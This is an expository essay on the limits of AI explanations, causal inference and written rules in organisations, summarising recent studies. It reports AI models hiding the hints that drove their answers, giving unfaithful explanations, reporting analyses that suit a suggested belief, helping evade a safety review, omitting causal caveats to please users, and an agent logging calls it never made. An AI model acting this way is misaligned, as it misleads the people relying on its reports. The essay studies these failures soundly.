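**Reasons missing from the answer.** Many LLMs write out a chain of thought, a long working text, before they answer, but someone who uses one at work may see only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases the model followed the hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4 percent of these cases, the chain of thought contained words connected with the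 hint but the visible answer did not. This share ranged from 19.6 to 94.7 percent across the models. In another 11.8 percent of the cases, neither the chain of thought nor the answer contained such words.

An office equivalent would be a prompt that mentions in passing that the director likes supplier B. The model might refer to this in its working, recommend supplier B, and give delivery times as the reason.

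Young's exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern, because a keyword search misses paraphrases and picks up words used for other reasons. In *Lie to Me* (2026), which also used hints, the share of reasoning counted as faithful depended heavily on the method. One LLM judge rated 69.7 percent of the reasoning as faithful, while a method that combined text-matching rules with another model gave 82.6 percent.

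**Changes that would reverse the answer.** A user can also ask an LLM for a counterfactual, a change to the facts that would reverse its decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven LLMs to predict income, house prices or heart disease from a few facts, and then to alter the facts so that their prediction would change. They checked in a fresh conversation whether each altered case changed the prediction.

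On the income task, the alterations worked 97 percent of the time on average, but they were much larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to make a cheaper house worth more than 1.5 million dollars, in 46 percent of cases it chose the biggest house the task allowed. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the success rate on the income task fell to 36 percent. A refused borrower might therefore get a true but useless explanation, such as that clearing all debts and doubling their income would have secured the loan, or a more practical but false one, such as that owing 500 less would have been enough.

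Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models from two families on judging film reviews and the logical relation between sentences. Larger models did better, with the share of alterations that changed the model's answer rising by 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found no clear link with general ability, but they tested no very small models, so size may matter mainly among small models.

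Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify their key reasons before altering the text. The alterations then more closely matched the evidence people had marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often. An organisation that tells its chatbot to give the main reasons first may get explanations that look better but are less faithful.

Some LLM explanations give missing information as the reason for rejecting an option. For example, a bank's chatbot might object that a file contains no proof of income. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested such claims on six small open models, using quiz questions about films and people. In about 32 percent of the specific claims, the supposedly missing fact was in the description.

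Where the fact really was missing from the rejected option, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and asked the model again. With three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. When only one of the two sentences changed the choice, it was the relevant one 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. The same comparison gave no clear result with three other models, or when the first three had six options instead of four. The stated objection sometimes mattered, but adding almost any text to the rejected option could also make the model more likely to choose it.

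**Usefulness for prediction.** All these tests are designed to find failures. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, and measured how much it helps. The 18 models they tested, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, answered questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Other LLMs then predicted each model's answers to 7,000 slightly different cases, first without its explanation and then with it.

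The researchers divided the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible. If observers were right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, they gained 9 points out of a possible 30, a score of 30 percent. The actual scores ran from 11 to 37 percent, so the explanations were informative but left most of the observers' errors in place. Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every observer who read them predicted wrongly. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die on the principle of not taking active measures, but it took active measures when the researchers swapped the genders of the people involved.

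The positive result looked weaker when the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Scores, which had averaged 30 to 36 percent, dropped by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any sensible explanation of the answer, and only a small part from whatever the model could report about itself.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that read a model's internal activity rather than rely on its own account. None helped another LLM predict how changes to a prompt would affect the model's behaviour. Changing the prompt and running the model again was far more informative. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two quantities in it were called "max" and "min". When the researchers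 renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. In another case, they traced a model's willingness to help an employee secretly get round a safety review to one line in its instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Each investigation like this cost about one or two dollars.

Repeated runs with one thing changed are therefore a better guide to what affects a model's answer than the model's own explanation, and an organisation can do them without access to the model's internals. They do not show whether the answer is right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers, so a firm that catches its chatbot giving a false reason has not shown that the recommendation was bad.

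### Different questions that begin with "why"

People in an organisation ask "why" about more than a model's output. Fettke and colleagues sort these questions by whether they concern a particular case, the design of the process, an AI component or the system's authority to act. The table adapts their scheme to the bank.

| Question | Who might ask | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model score the bakery at 14 percent? | Loan officer, customer | Shapley values or a counterfactual. For an LLM, repeated runs with changed inputs |
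| Why did this file go to the senior team? | Branch staff, operations manager | A log of the steps taken and the rules applied |
| Why do we refuse above 10 percent? | New officer, business analyst | Policy documents and the people who set the cut-off |
| Why could the software refuse without asking anyone? | Compliance officer, auditor | A record of who gave it that authority, and within what limits |

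With SHAP, the bank can answer only the first question. The bakery's refusal depends as much on the cut-off as on the score, so even a perfect explanation of the 14 percent gives the customer at most half of the reason for it. The rest has to come from logs and policy documents, and if nobody wrote down why the cut-off is 10 percent, no explanation method can recover the reason. An LLM will produce a fluent answer to all four questions, whether or not it has the records it needs.

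What people want to do next also affects what they need to know. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) showed nine doctors and five teachers mock screens from AI tools that recommended drug doses or computer science courses. The participants described 12 kinds of information they would use for 60 different actions, such as phoning a pharmacist or talking to a student's caregiver. The researchers note that a doctor may want to know whether the tool considered a drug interaction. A ranking of inputs would help with that only if it included interactions. The participants were describing what they expected to do after seeing a mock-up, which may differ from what they would do on a busy ward.

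### Why an explanation cannot replace a justification

The bank's refusal letter needs a justification, which is easily confused with an explanation of how the model reached its decision. Martens and colleagues count justifying individual decisions among the five main purposes of AI explanations. Their example of an unfaithful explanation is a loan refusal that cites "employment stability" when the model does not use it. Unstable employment might be a good reason to refuse a loan, but it played no part in this refusal.

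Running the model again with a changed input can test an explanation but not a justification. To check a justification, a manager or court asks whether the facts are accurate, whether policy and law permit the reason, and whether the reason is strong enough to support the decision. If debt contributed -12.5 to the model's output, the bank knows what to examine, but it still has to show that the debt figure is right and that a debt of that size justifies refusal.

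An LLM can help draft justifications because it can compare a file with the credit manual and set out the arguments for refusing. It is a mistake for the bank to present this draft as an account of how its scoring model reached 14 percent. If the bank wants its stated reasons to be the real ones, it can have an officer base the decision on them, or use a scoring rule simple enough to print in the letter.

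### Developers writing for nurses and patients

Developers often have to turn the output of explanation software into words or pictures for its audience. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how well developers do this and whether a written policy helps. The 194 participants were graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning, and 63 percent had worked, interned or done research as data scientists.

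Each spent about eight hours on explanations for an imaginary device that checks eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They had to write general information about the device and explain a single patient's result.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly gave 124 students one of six versions of a policy on explanations and did not grade them on compliance. The versions differed in length and stated purpose, such as preserving people's dignity, but the wording made almost no difference to compliance. In the second experiment, all 70 students received the long version, and graders marked them on whether they followed it. Compliance rose for almost every requirement the researchers checked.

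The explanations themselves hardly improved. The researchers judged that 87.7 percent of the explanations of individual results required knowledge of machine learning in the first experiment, and 85.7 percent did in the second. Many students highlighted parts of the photograph without describing what the highlighting meant. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a string of numbers. Only four of the explanations of individual results met the eighth-grade reading level that the policy required. The one clear improvement from enforcement was that more students related the general information to how clinics would use the device.

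The second group came from a different semester, and the researchers also told them to write for nurses and patients, whereas the first group had chosen their own audience. Clearer instructions may therefore explain some of the rise in compliance. It is more striking, then, that quality did not improve, since the second group had both the pressure and the named audience. But no nurses or patients rated the results, and a company's developers would probably have had access to a clinician.

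One of the few explanations that the researchers considered suitable told the patient that the scan showed a serious form of the disease, described what the disease does to the eye, and advised seeing a specialist urgently. It did not explain how the device reached its result. The clinicians the researchers consulted preferred less technical detail than even the better explanations contained. For many patients, it may be best to answer "why?" by saying clearly what the result means, what to do next and whom to ask, and to keep the technical account for people who can check it.

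### Accountability and its imitation

Martens and colleagues argue that explanations may create an illusion of accountability. A single decision usually has several correct explanations, and the organisation chooses which one to show. In their example, a bank tells a refused applicant that a higher income, ten more years in the job and a smaller loan would have led to approval. It does not tell her that it would have approved the same application from a man, and she has no way to find out. The bank can then cite its explanations as evidence of openness while nobody examines how the applicant's sex affected the decision.

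The argument also applies to honest developers, who can hide the same fact by accident if they pick the explanation that looks most sensible or if their software reports only the closest counterfactual.

Defenders reply that explanations help developers find faults, which Martens and colleagues accept as a legitimate purpose. The misreading of computer code, for example, became clear once researchers had tested an explanation. But explanations do not always help. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 people with experience in machine learning to analyse a dataset and a model. Those who received charts from explanation tools such as SHAP spent a fifth as much time as those without them, and their answers were 17 percent less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem. Participants who were more sceptical and less confident tended to give more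 accurate answers.

The charts seem to have encouraged people to stop at the first plausible answer. Some developers treat an explanation as a hypothesis and change the input to test it, which most of these participants did not do. Separate experiments test whether explanations improve the decisions of the professionals who use a tool.

The other reply is that explanations let people contest decisions. An applicant who learns that debt lowered the score, and knows that the debt figure is out of date, can report a specific error. This works only if they can see the data the bank used and reach someone with the power to correct the decision. Nahar and colleagues mention contesting decisions as one purpose of explanations but did not test it. Even under enforcement, only 20 percent of their second group disclosed which personal data the device used, and 47.1 percent gave a way to report misuse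 or harm. Many more of their explanations included technical detail than the information a patient would need to object.

A misleading explanation is hardest to maintain when someone outside the team that built the tool can run it with changed inputs. For example, an auditor can resubmit 200 refused applications with only the gender changed, rather than rely on the explanation the bank selected. Giving every customer the same access would carry risks. Martens and colleagues warn that people can use repeated explanations to reconstruct a model or evade a fraud check. A bank could reasonably give the auditor full access, and give the customer an accurate reason for the decision, the data behind it and the name of a person who can reopen the case.

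## Why predicting an outcome is not knowing its cause

The bakery's 14 percent score is a forecast, but the loan officer wants to know what would change if the bank lent less. Organisations often use forecasts to choose whom to call, treat, inspect or refuse, and even a very accurate forecast can lead them to choose badly.

### Calling the customers most likely to leave

Suppose a phone company can make 1,000 calls to persuade customers to stay. Its predictive model has sorted 2,000 customers into two equal groups.

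| Group of 1,000 | Leave if not called | Leave if called | Customers kept by 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 400 (40%) | 380 (38%) | 20 |
| Low risk | 150 (15%) | 70 (7%) | 80 |

Calling the low-risk group keeps 80 customers, while calling the high-risk group, which is the natural plan, keeps only 20. The model's forecasts of 40 percent and 15 percent are exactly right, but many high-risk customers may already have signed with a competitor, while low-risk customers may have a small grievance that a call can settle. To choose whom to call, the company needs to know how much a call reduces each group's chance of leaving, which a better forecast of who will leave would not show. Marketers call this reduction lift, and it can be negative if a call reminds people that their contract has run out.

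### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels. At the level of association, someone asks how likely Y is among cases where X was observed, which Pearl writes as P(Y|X). At the level of intervention, someone asks how likely Y would be if they made X happen, regardless of what would otherwise have caused it, which he writes as P(Y|do(X)). At the counterfactual level, someone knows how a particular case turned out and asks how it would have turned out if X had been different.

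The first two can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the phone company's staff called 800 of the high-risk customers and 200 of the low-risk ones last year, and customers left at the rates in the table. Of the 1,000 customers called, 318 left (304 high-risk and 14 low-risk), or 31.8 percent. Of the 1,000 not called, 200 left (80 high-risk and 120 low-risk), or 20 percent. An analyst who compared only those totals would conclude that calls drive customers away, although the calls reduced departures in both groups. Risk is a confounder because it influenced both who got a call and who left.

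If risk is the only confounder, the analyst can remove the distortion by working out the rate within each group and then weighting the groups by their share of all customers:

$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_z P(Y\mid X,z)\,P(z)$$

Here z is the risk group. If the company called everyone, 22.5 percent would leave (0.38 × 0.5 + 0.07 × 0.5). If it called nobody, 27.5 percent would leave (0.40 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5). Calls therefore reduce departures by 5 percentage points on average.

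The formula works only if every group includes both called and uncalled customers. If staff had called all the high-risk customers, nobody could work out the 40 percent from the records. z must also cover every confounder, and the records alone cannot show whether it does. Suppose a company knows only that 30 percent of called customers left and 20 percent of the others did. Calls may have no effect, and staff may have rung the people who had sounded angry. It is also possible that staff picked names at random and the calls drove away one customer in ten. Both explanations fit the same records, so even a very capable analyst or AI cannot tell from those records which is right. The company has to find out how staff chose whom to call, or run an experiment that picks customers at random. Random choice removes the confounding, so P(Y|X) then equals P(Y|do(X)).

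Even a perfect experiment leaves some counterfactual questions open, such as whether a low-risk customer who was called and stayed would have left without the call. Out of 100 low-risk customers, 93 stay if called and 85 stay if not. If calls never drive anyone away, 8 of the 93, about 9 percent, stayed because of the call. But the totals would be the same if calls won over all 15 who would have left and drove away 7 who would have stayed. In that case, 15 of the 93, about 16 percent, stayed because of the call. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases because no customer is both called and not called, so a bonus for each "customer saved" would depend on an assumption about how many customers the calls drove away.

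### Two cases from before LLMs

In *Retention Futility* (2018), Eva Ascarza of Harvard Business School used two field experiments and machine learning to test the usual strategy of targeting the customers most likely to leave. Because the companies had chosen at random which customers to target, Ascarza could estimate both each kind of customer's risk of leaving and the lift, meaning how much targeting reduced that risk. The customers at highest risk were not necessarily the best targets, and choosing customers by lift worked better. The paper won an award for questioning an assumption that, according to the award committee, researchers and practitioners shared (American Marketing Association, 2019).

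A later paper, *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, also accounts for profit. Its method ranks customers by how much profit an offer is expected to add after its cost, and it produced more profitable campaigns than competing models in two field experiments. Neither paper implies that companies should always target low-risk customers. In some businesses, the customers most likely to leave may also be the easiest to persuade, and a company can find out by testing its offer on a random sample.

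The best-known medical example comes from a 1990s project on pneumonia, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. The researchers wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One model learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals often sent these patients straight to intensive care, which saved lives. If a hospital had used the rule to send them home, it would have taken away the care that lowered their risk.

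The hospital needed to know the chance of death if it sent a patient with asthma home, but its records mainly showed what happened when it treated such patients intensively. Shapley values would have correctly shown that asthma lowered the model's predicted risk. The researchers noticed the problem because the model was a list of readable rules. Reading the rules helped only because people with medical knowledge knew how hospitals treated asthma and could see that one rule made no sense as advice. The researchers then decided against using a more accurate neural network on patients, since it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could read.

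### How well agents estimate effects

The pneumonia models were not built to estimate effects. An LLM agent, by contrast, can choose a causal method, write the code and discuss possible confounders. The economist Serafin Grundl tested this on DACA, a US programme that lets some immigrants who arrived as children stay and work. Three AI agents and 146 human research teams estimated how eligibility affected full-time employment.

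According to RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026), everyone in the study received the same data and three tasks. Teams designed their own analysis in the first task, followed a prescribed research design in the second, and worked from a cleaned dataset within a tight framework in the third. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, reports that the agents and the humans generally reached similar median estimates. Estimates varied considerably between runs of the same agent, but the human teams produced more extreme values.

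Grundl also had three LLMs compare 300 groups of four submissions. Each group had one submission from a human team and three from agents. All three LLMs ranked the human submissions last on average. Two of them were judging work by their own model, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no submission in the contest. LLMs may still favour the way LLMs write up an analysis, so the ranking is weaker evidence than the estimates.

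Similar medians do not prove accuracy either, because nobody knows the true effect of DACA, and economists and agents could be making the same mistake. Researchers can measure accuracy on artificial data, where they set the true effect themselves. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) reports such a test, using datasets from a 2016 competition between causal methods. The agent, which followed a workflow set up by its developers, was competitive with 44 earlier entries, many of them tuned by hand. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect in about 95 percent of the datasets, as they should. But the organisers had made sure that the data included every confounder, and a bank cannot be sure that its loan files do.

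Agents can also find causal errors in published research. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) re-examined ten studies from a leading management journal, most of which estimated the effect of some change. One agent listed ways to analyse each study's data, a second ruled out the invalid ones before anyone had seen a result, a third ran the rest, and a fourth checked the work. The agents reproduced the original estimates in all ten cases, for tens of dollars per paper.

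In three of the papers, the agents rated the researchers' own main choice as invalid. One paper had selected its sample using something that happened after the change it was studying. A bank would make the same mistake if it compared large and small loans only among businesses still trading a year later, because it would leave out the businesses that the loans had failed to save. Across the ten papers, the share of analyses the agents considered valid that kept both the direction and the statistical significance of the published result ranged from 0 to 78 percent. Another AI agent decided what was valid, and Gao and Xiao withheld the names of the papers to protect their authors, so outsiders cannot easily check these verdicts. Still, spotting this kind of sample selection requires understanding why a comparison misleads, which is more than forecasting an outcome.

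### Different answers from the same data

An organisation that runs an agent only once gets one of many possible answers. RM Compare notes that repeated runs of the same model in Grundl's study sometimes differed even on whether the effect was positive or negative.

Some disagreement arises because the person asking left a choice open without knowing it. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026), Gao and Xiao asked 150 agents whether the trading volume of a large US share fund had changed between 2015 and 2024. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6 percent a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a fall of nearly 5 percent a year. Both groups were right about what they had measured. This question was only about a trend, and a causal question also requires choosing whom to compare and what to adjust for.

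Agreement between runs can mislead too. In *AI "Errors"* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 repeated a project on trends in a futures market that 164 human teams had already completed. The model's estimates were less spread out than the human ones because it kept choosing the same few methods, and on the more complex questions they were also shifted away from the human estimates. The paper does not assume that the humans were right, since some common human choices are also debatable. But ten matching runs may reflect the same habitual choice of methods, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among ten analysts who trained in different places.

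AI agents sometimes use as many methods as people, or more. In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues ran two agents 20 times each on the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. OpenAI's Codex tried about as many statistical models per run as human teams did, and Anthropic's Claude Code tried about three times as many. Both agents' estimates were mostly similar to the human ones, and the most common result for both agents and people was no clear effect. How much methods vary probably depends on the agent and the task, so an organisation would have to measure this for its own agents and tasks.

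### Telling an agent what to find

The wording of a request can change the result even when the data stay the same. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four LLMs on three datasets. One hypothesis was that football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Some prompts described the hypothesis being tested as implausible, some described it as plausible, and others told the LLM to look for analyses that would support it. Depending on the dataset, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the prompt that pushed hardest for support than with the one that described the hypothesis as implausible. Describing it as plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results, but the prompt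 wording still affected the conclusions of the runs that passed.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving an AI agent a stated belief could be enough to change the result it reported. They gave each agent a short paragraph of opinion, for example that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged after that because they tried different models and then reported results that suited their beliefs.

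On the immigration question, the gap between the two sides was 72 percent of the gap between human teams with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even when the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare. Careful reading would seldom have exposed the problem. The researchers showed 40 summaries of the agents' analyses to reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field. For 31 of them, most reviewers found no major error. Each choice was defensible, and the summaries did not mention the 99 models that the agent had left out.

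Alizadeh and colleagues got a different result with newer AI models. Telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policy did not clearly change their verdicts. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Miao and colleagues made every agent search through 100 models and pick one, which gives a belief many opportunities to influence the outcome. They also compared two opposite beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none.

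Telling the agents to pick the defensible approach that best matched the hypothesis had a much larger effect on one of them. Claude Code went from supporting the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs to supporting it in 18, although its estimates hardly changed. Codex went only from 3 to 5. A manager who asks an agent to show that the retention calls worked may therefore get sound figures with a conclusion the figures do not support, and someone who reads only the summary will miss this.

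### Advice without a warning

The agents in these experiments had a dataset and instructions to analyse it. Many managers instead paste a single statistic into a chatbot and ask what to do. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested whether LLMs warn users who do this that a correlation may not show a cause.

Okumura wrote six scenarios about companies adopting AI. In one, companies that had adopted AI had labour costs 15 percent lower on average, but they may have differed from other companies in size and industry. In another, companies with AI agents held fewer meetings, but they may have bought the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings. None of the scenarios contained enough evidence for a causal claim.

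Each scenario came in two versions with the same statistics. The academic version was a request to examine the data logically in terms of cause and effect. The practical version was a request for management advice, usually in a form the user could present at a meeting. Four LLMs answered each version ten times, giving 480 responses. A separate run of Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four models tested, scored every response from 0 to 3. A response counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required naming a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation, rather than vaguely advising careful thought.

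In a second experiment, Okumura repeated the practical prompts and followed each answer with one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

| Model | Cautious when asked to examine causes | Cautious when asked for advice | Cautious after being asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
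| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Almost all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user described another company's experience and asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. In that scenario, 34 of 40 responses named a specific causal problem. Only 1 of 200 did in the other five scenarios, where the user had already chosen a direction and wanted help proposing, planning or explaining it. Okumura noticed this pattern after seeing the results, and one scenario is too few to establish it. If it holds up, whether the question assumes an answer affects the advice more than the business setting does.

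Okumura interprets the results as evidence that training models to be helpful suppresses a caution they are able to express. The follow-up results show that the models could identify the problems. But the academic prompt and the follow-up both included instructions to think about causes, and the advice prompts did not. The experiment therefore shows that LLMs seldom raise causal doubts unprompted when someone wants a plan, but not why. Okumura also capped most responses at about 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments), so some long action plans may have been cut off before their caveats.

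The experiment also had no scenario with good evidence, such as a large randomised trial. A model that warned about confounders every time would have scored perfectly, so the recovery could reflect either good judgement or a readiness to add caveats on request. A follow-up study could settle this by testing whether the model can distinguish sound evidence from unsound. It should also put the same questions to human consultants, who might likewise produce the requested slides without mentioning selection bias.

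The numbers also may not generalise, because all the prompts were in Japanese and on one topic. Okumura checked 50 of the automatic scores by hand and agreed with 90 percent of them, but all 50 were for advice from a single model, so the agreement rate may differ for the others. Still, a 10 percent scoring error rate would be too small to explain the drop of more than 80 percentage points in every model.

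### Whether AI lacks theories

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that AI and people differ in kind. An LLM learns which words tend to occur together in existing text. By their estimate, the LLMs of early 2024 trained on 13 trillion tokens, which would take a person more than 164,000 years to read, while a five-year-old has heard about 36.5 million words. They conclude that people must learn in another way, by forming theories about how things work and using them to decide what to try, which produces data that did not exist before.

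A theory can also contradict the available evidence, a mismatch that Felin and Holweg call a data-belief asymmetry. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. Respected nineteenth-century scientists had reasons to think it impractical, and failed attempts supported their view. People who believed in it anyway identified the problems they had to solve, ran experiments and eventually flew. A system that relied on the data of the time would have recommended giving up.

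In Pearl's terms, Felin and Holweg place AI at the level of association and reserve intervention for people. But training on associations between words doesn't necessarily limit a system to reasoning about associations between things, because the text it learns from includes reports of experiments, textbooks on confounding and arguments about what caused what. People also learn most of what they know about causes by reading or listening, which is how most of them know that smoking causes cancer.

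In 2024 there was good evidence for doubting LLMs' skill at causal reasoning. Okumura describes CLadder, a 2023 benchmark of about 10,000 problems covering all three of Pearl's levels, on which even the then-leading models made systematic errors about interventions and counterfactuals. In the 2026 results, agents matched economists' median estimates, recovered known effects from artificial data and identified an invalid sample in a published study, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to reason about causes. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), an essay in a strategy journal, still lists causal reasoning among AI's significant limitations, citing Felin and Holweg.

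Felin and Holweg could reply that people had done the theorising before these tests began. Someone had already thought to ask whether DACA affects employment and had collected suitable data. The tests do not show whether an agent at the phone company would have suspected that small grievances, rather than risk, determine who responds to a call. The objection is fair, but it concerns the choice of question rather than the ability to analyse it. People and AI can also work together. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes Aristotle, a system of several AI agents designed to help strategists form, test and refine causal theories, with the strategist still in charge.

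Felin and Holweg's emphasis on experiments is more convincing, but it has little to do with human minds. An economist who has only last year's call records faces the same limits as an agent with the same records. An agent could design a randomised test of retention calls and, with access to the company's systems, run it, but the company decides whether to allow that.

### What the loan officer can find out

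Suppose the loan officer asks an agent whether lending the bakery $30,000 instead of $60,000 would make repayment more likely. The agent may well be able to choose a suitable method and recognise that past officers gave smaller loans to businesses that worried them. The bank should still run it several times with a neutrally worded question and check the estimates as well as the conclusion.

If those officers acted on phone calls that nobody recorded, better analysis will not help, because the records fit more than one answer. To help with future cases, the bank could start recording why officers reduce loans. It could also run an experiment that randomly gives applicants near the cut-off either the full amount or half. If 14 percent of businesses defaulted on full loans and 9 percent on half loans, the bank would need about 635 loans of each size for an 80 percent chance of detecting the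 difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. No single branch makes that many. The results would take years, and some businesses would get an amount that turned out to be wrong for them.

The officer may also never learn that the evidence is missing. If the officer asks an LLM how to structure a smaller loan for the bakery, it will probably produce a repayment schedule without mentioning that nobody knows whether a smaller loan is safer. Okumura suggests giving the causal check to an agent that has no part in drafting the proposal, though nobody has yet tested this in an organisation. The officer can get some of the benefit by asking, in a new conversation, what evidence would show that lending less improves repayment. A good answer will list what the bank does not know. The officer will still have to decide on the baker's loan without that evidence.

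## Why written rules do not capture an organisation's norms

Even if a bank gives an LLM its whole credit manual, the LLM may still reject a bakery's loan application without the phone call that everyone at the branch would expect. Tools breach norms in four ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Breach | At the bank | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The tool never received the rule | Officers phone long-standing customers before refusing them, but nobody wrote this down | Asking staff what they do, then telling the tool |
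| The tool misread the rule | Officers may "take the relationship into account", and the tool treats this as extra points for an old account | Clearer wording, and trial runs on past cases |
| The tool missed an accepted exception | The tool refuses, although a relative has offered a guarantee and officers normally accept one | Recording exceptions next to the rules |
| The tool put its task above the rule | An agent with orders to clear the backlog by Friday logs phone calls that it never made | Limits on what the agent can do, and checks on what it did |

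All four can look the same to the baker, who receives a refusal without a phone call. If the manager adds a sentence about phone calls to the manual, it will help only if the tool lacked that sentence. The agent that logged false calls already had it. A predictive model doesn't process written rules, so it can't misinterpret them, and it mostly breaches norms that nobody built into it.

### Work as practised and work as written

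Researchers studied how people's work differs from the written rules long before LLMs existed. Lucy Suchman argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that people use plans as a resource while they act, but that plans do not determine their actions in detail. In *Organizational learning and communities-of-practice* (1991), John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid compared "canonical" work, as described in manuals, training programmes and job descriptions, with the "noncanonical" work that people actually do. They argued that much of an organisation's learning and innovation happens in noncanonical work.

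Julian Orr's *Talking about Machines* (1996) describes photocopier technicians who had official repair documents but also improvised and told each other "war stories" about difficult machines. The stories preserved details that the documents left out, so a technician who departed from the documents could be doing the job well. Trade unions have long used this gap between written rules and good work by calling a work-to-rule, in which staff slow the work down by following every written rule exactly.

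These studies are about people, so they cannot show how often an LLM makes mistakes. An LLM also has more to draw on than the manual, because it has learned from a vast amount of text about how offices work. It could probably guess that a good bank phones a long-standing customer before refusing a loan. But it cannot learn from general text which customs a particular branch keeps or which it dropped last year.

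### Four gaps in what organisations write down

Li and Zhao (2026) apply this older research to AI in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*. They argue that organisations usually give a tool rules for what it should normally do, but leave out what experienced staff know about where those rules stop working. In their main example, a customer service rule says to show empathy to an upset customer before discussing a solution. When a customer disputing a refund keeps asking for the amount, the agent keeps offering sympathy, and the customer gets angrier.

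Li and Zhao separate four gaps that people often lump together as a lack of judgement:

- **Boundary.** The organisation recorded the rule but not the cases in which following it made things worse.
- **Runtime value.** Staff may know that the right response depends on what the customer needs, but the tool does not know what this customer needs. ("Runtime" means while the tool is handling the case.)
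- **Responsibility.** Nobody has the job of finding out. An instruction to send complex cases to a human does not tell that human what to decide.
- **Learning.** After the complaint, a manager adds "do not over-empathise" to the instructions. The new line does not help anyone tell the two kinds of customer apart.

Their method for closing the gaps has five named stages, Open, Is, But, Action and Result, which they shorten to O-I-B-A-R. With the refund customer it runs as follows:

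1. **Open.** The team states a judgement that could turn out to be wrong, for a definite kind of case: with renewing customers who dispute a price or refund, acknowledge feelings before discussing solutions.
2. **Is.** They add a condition under which it usually works, such as when the customer is visibly upset and has not yet asked for anything specific.
3. **But.** They add a real case in which it failed. The opposite of the "Is" statement will not do, because it contains no new information. The customer who wanted a figure does.
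4. **Comparison.** The team looks for the one thing that differed between success and failure. The empathy was the same, but the customers needed different things. This gives the agent a question to settle before it acts: does this customer need a hearing or a number?
5. **Action.** If the customer needs a number, the agent goes straight to the amount, the conditions and the timing.
6. **Result.** If that resolves the dispute, the team keeps the distinction. If the customer objects that similar customers got more, the distinction cannot explain the failure, and the team considers adding fairness as a new factor.

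When the agent can't answer the question in step 4, it can pass the case to a person along with the question.

Li and Zhao propose this method but report no test of whether it improves anyone's decisions. They suggest one in which researchers would give people or AI tools either the original rule or the same rule with its recorded failures and its question, then compare the two groups on new borderline cases. Much of the method is old, as Li and Zhao acknowledge, but the combination is untested. AI researchers were teaching programs with near misses in 1970, and psychologists have long interviewed experts about difficult incidents.

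A team using the method also has to decide when it has collected enough exceptions. Suppose that T cases in a row reveal no new factor. Li and Zhao show that, with confidence 1 − δ, the chance that the next case reveals one satisfies

$$p_{\text{new}}\le 1-\delta^{1/T}$$

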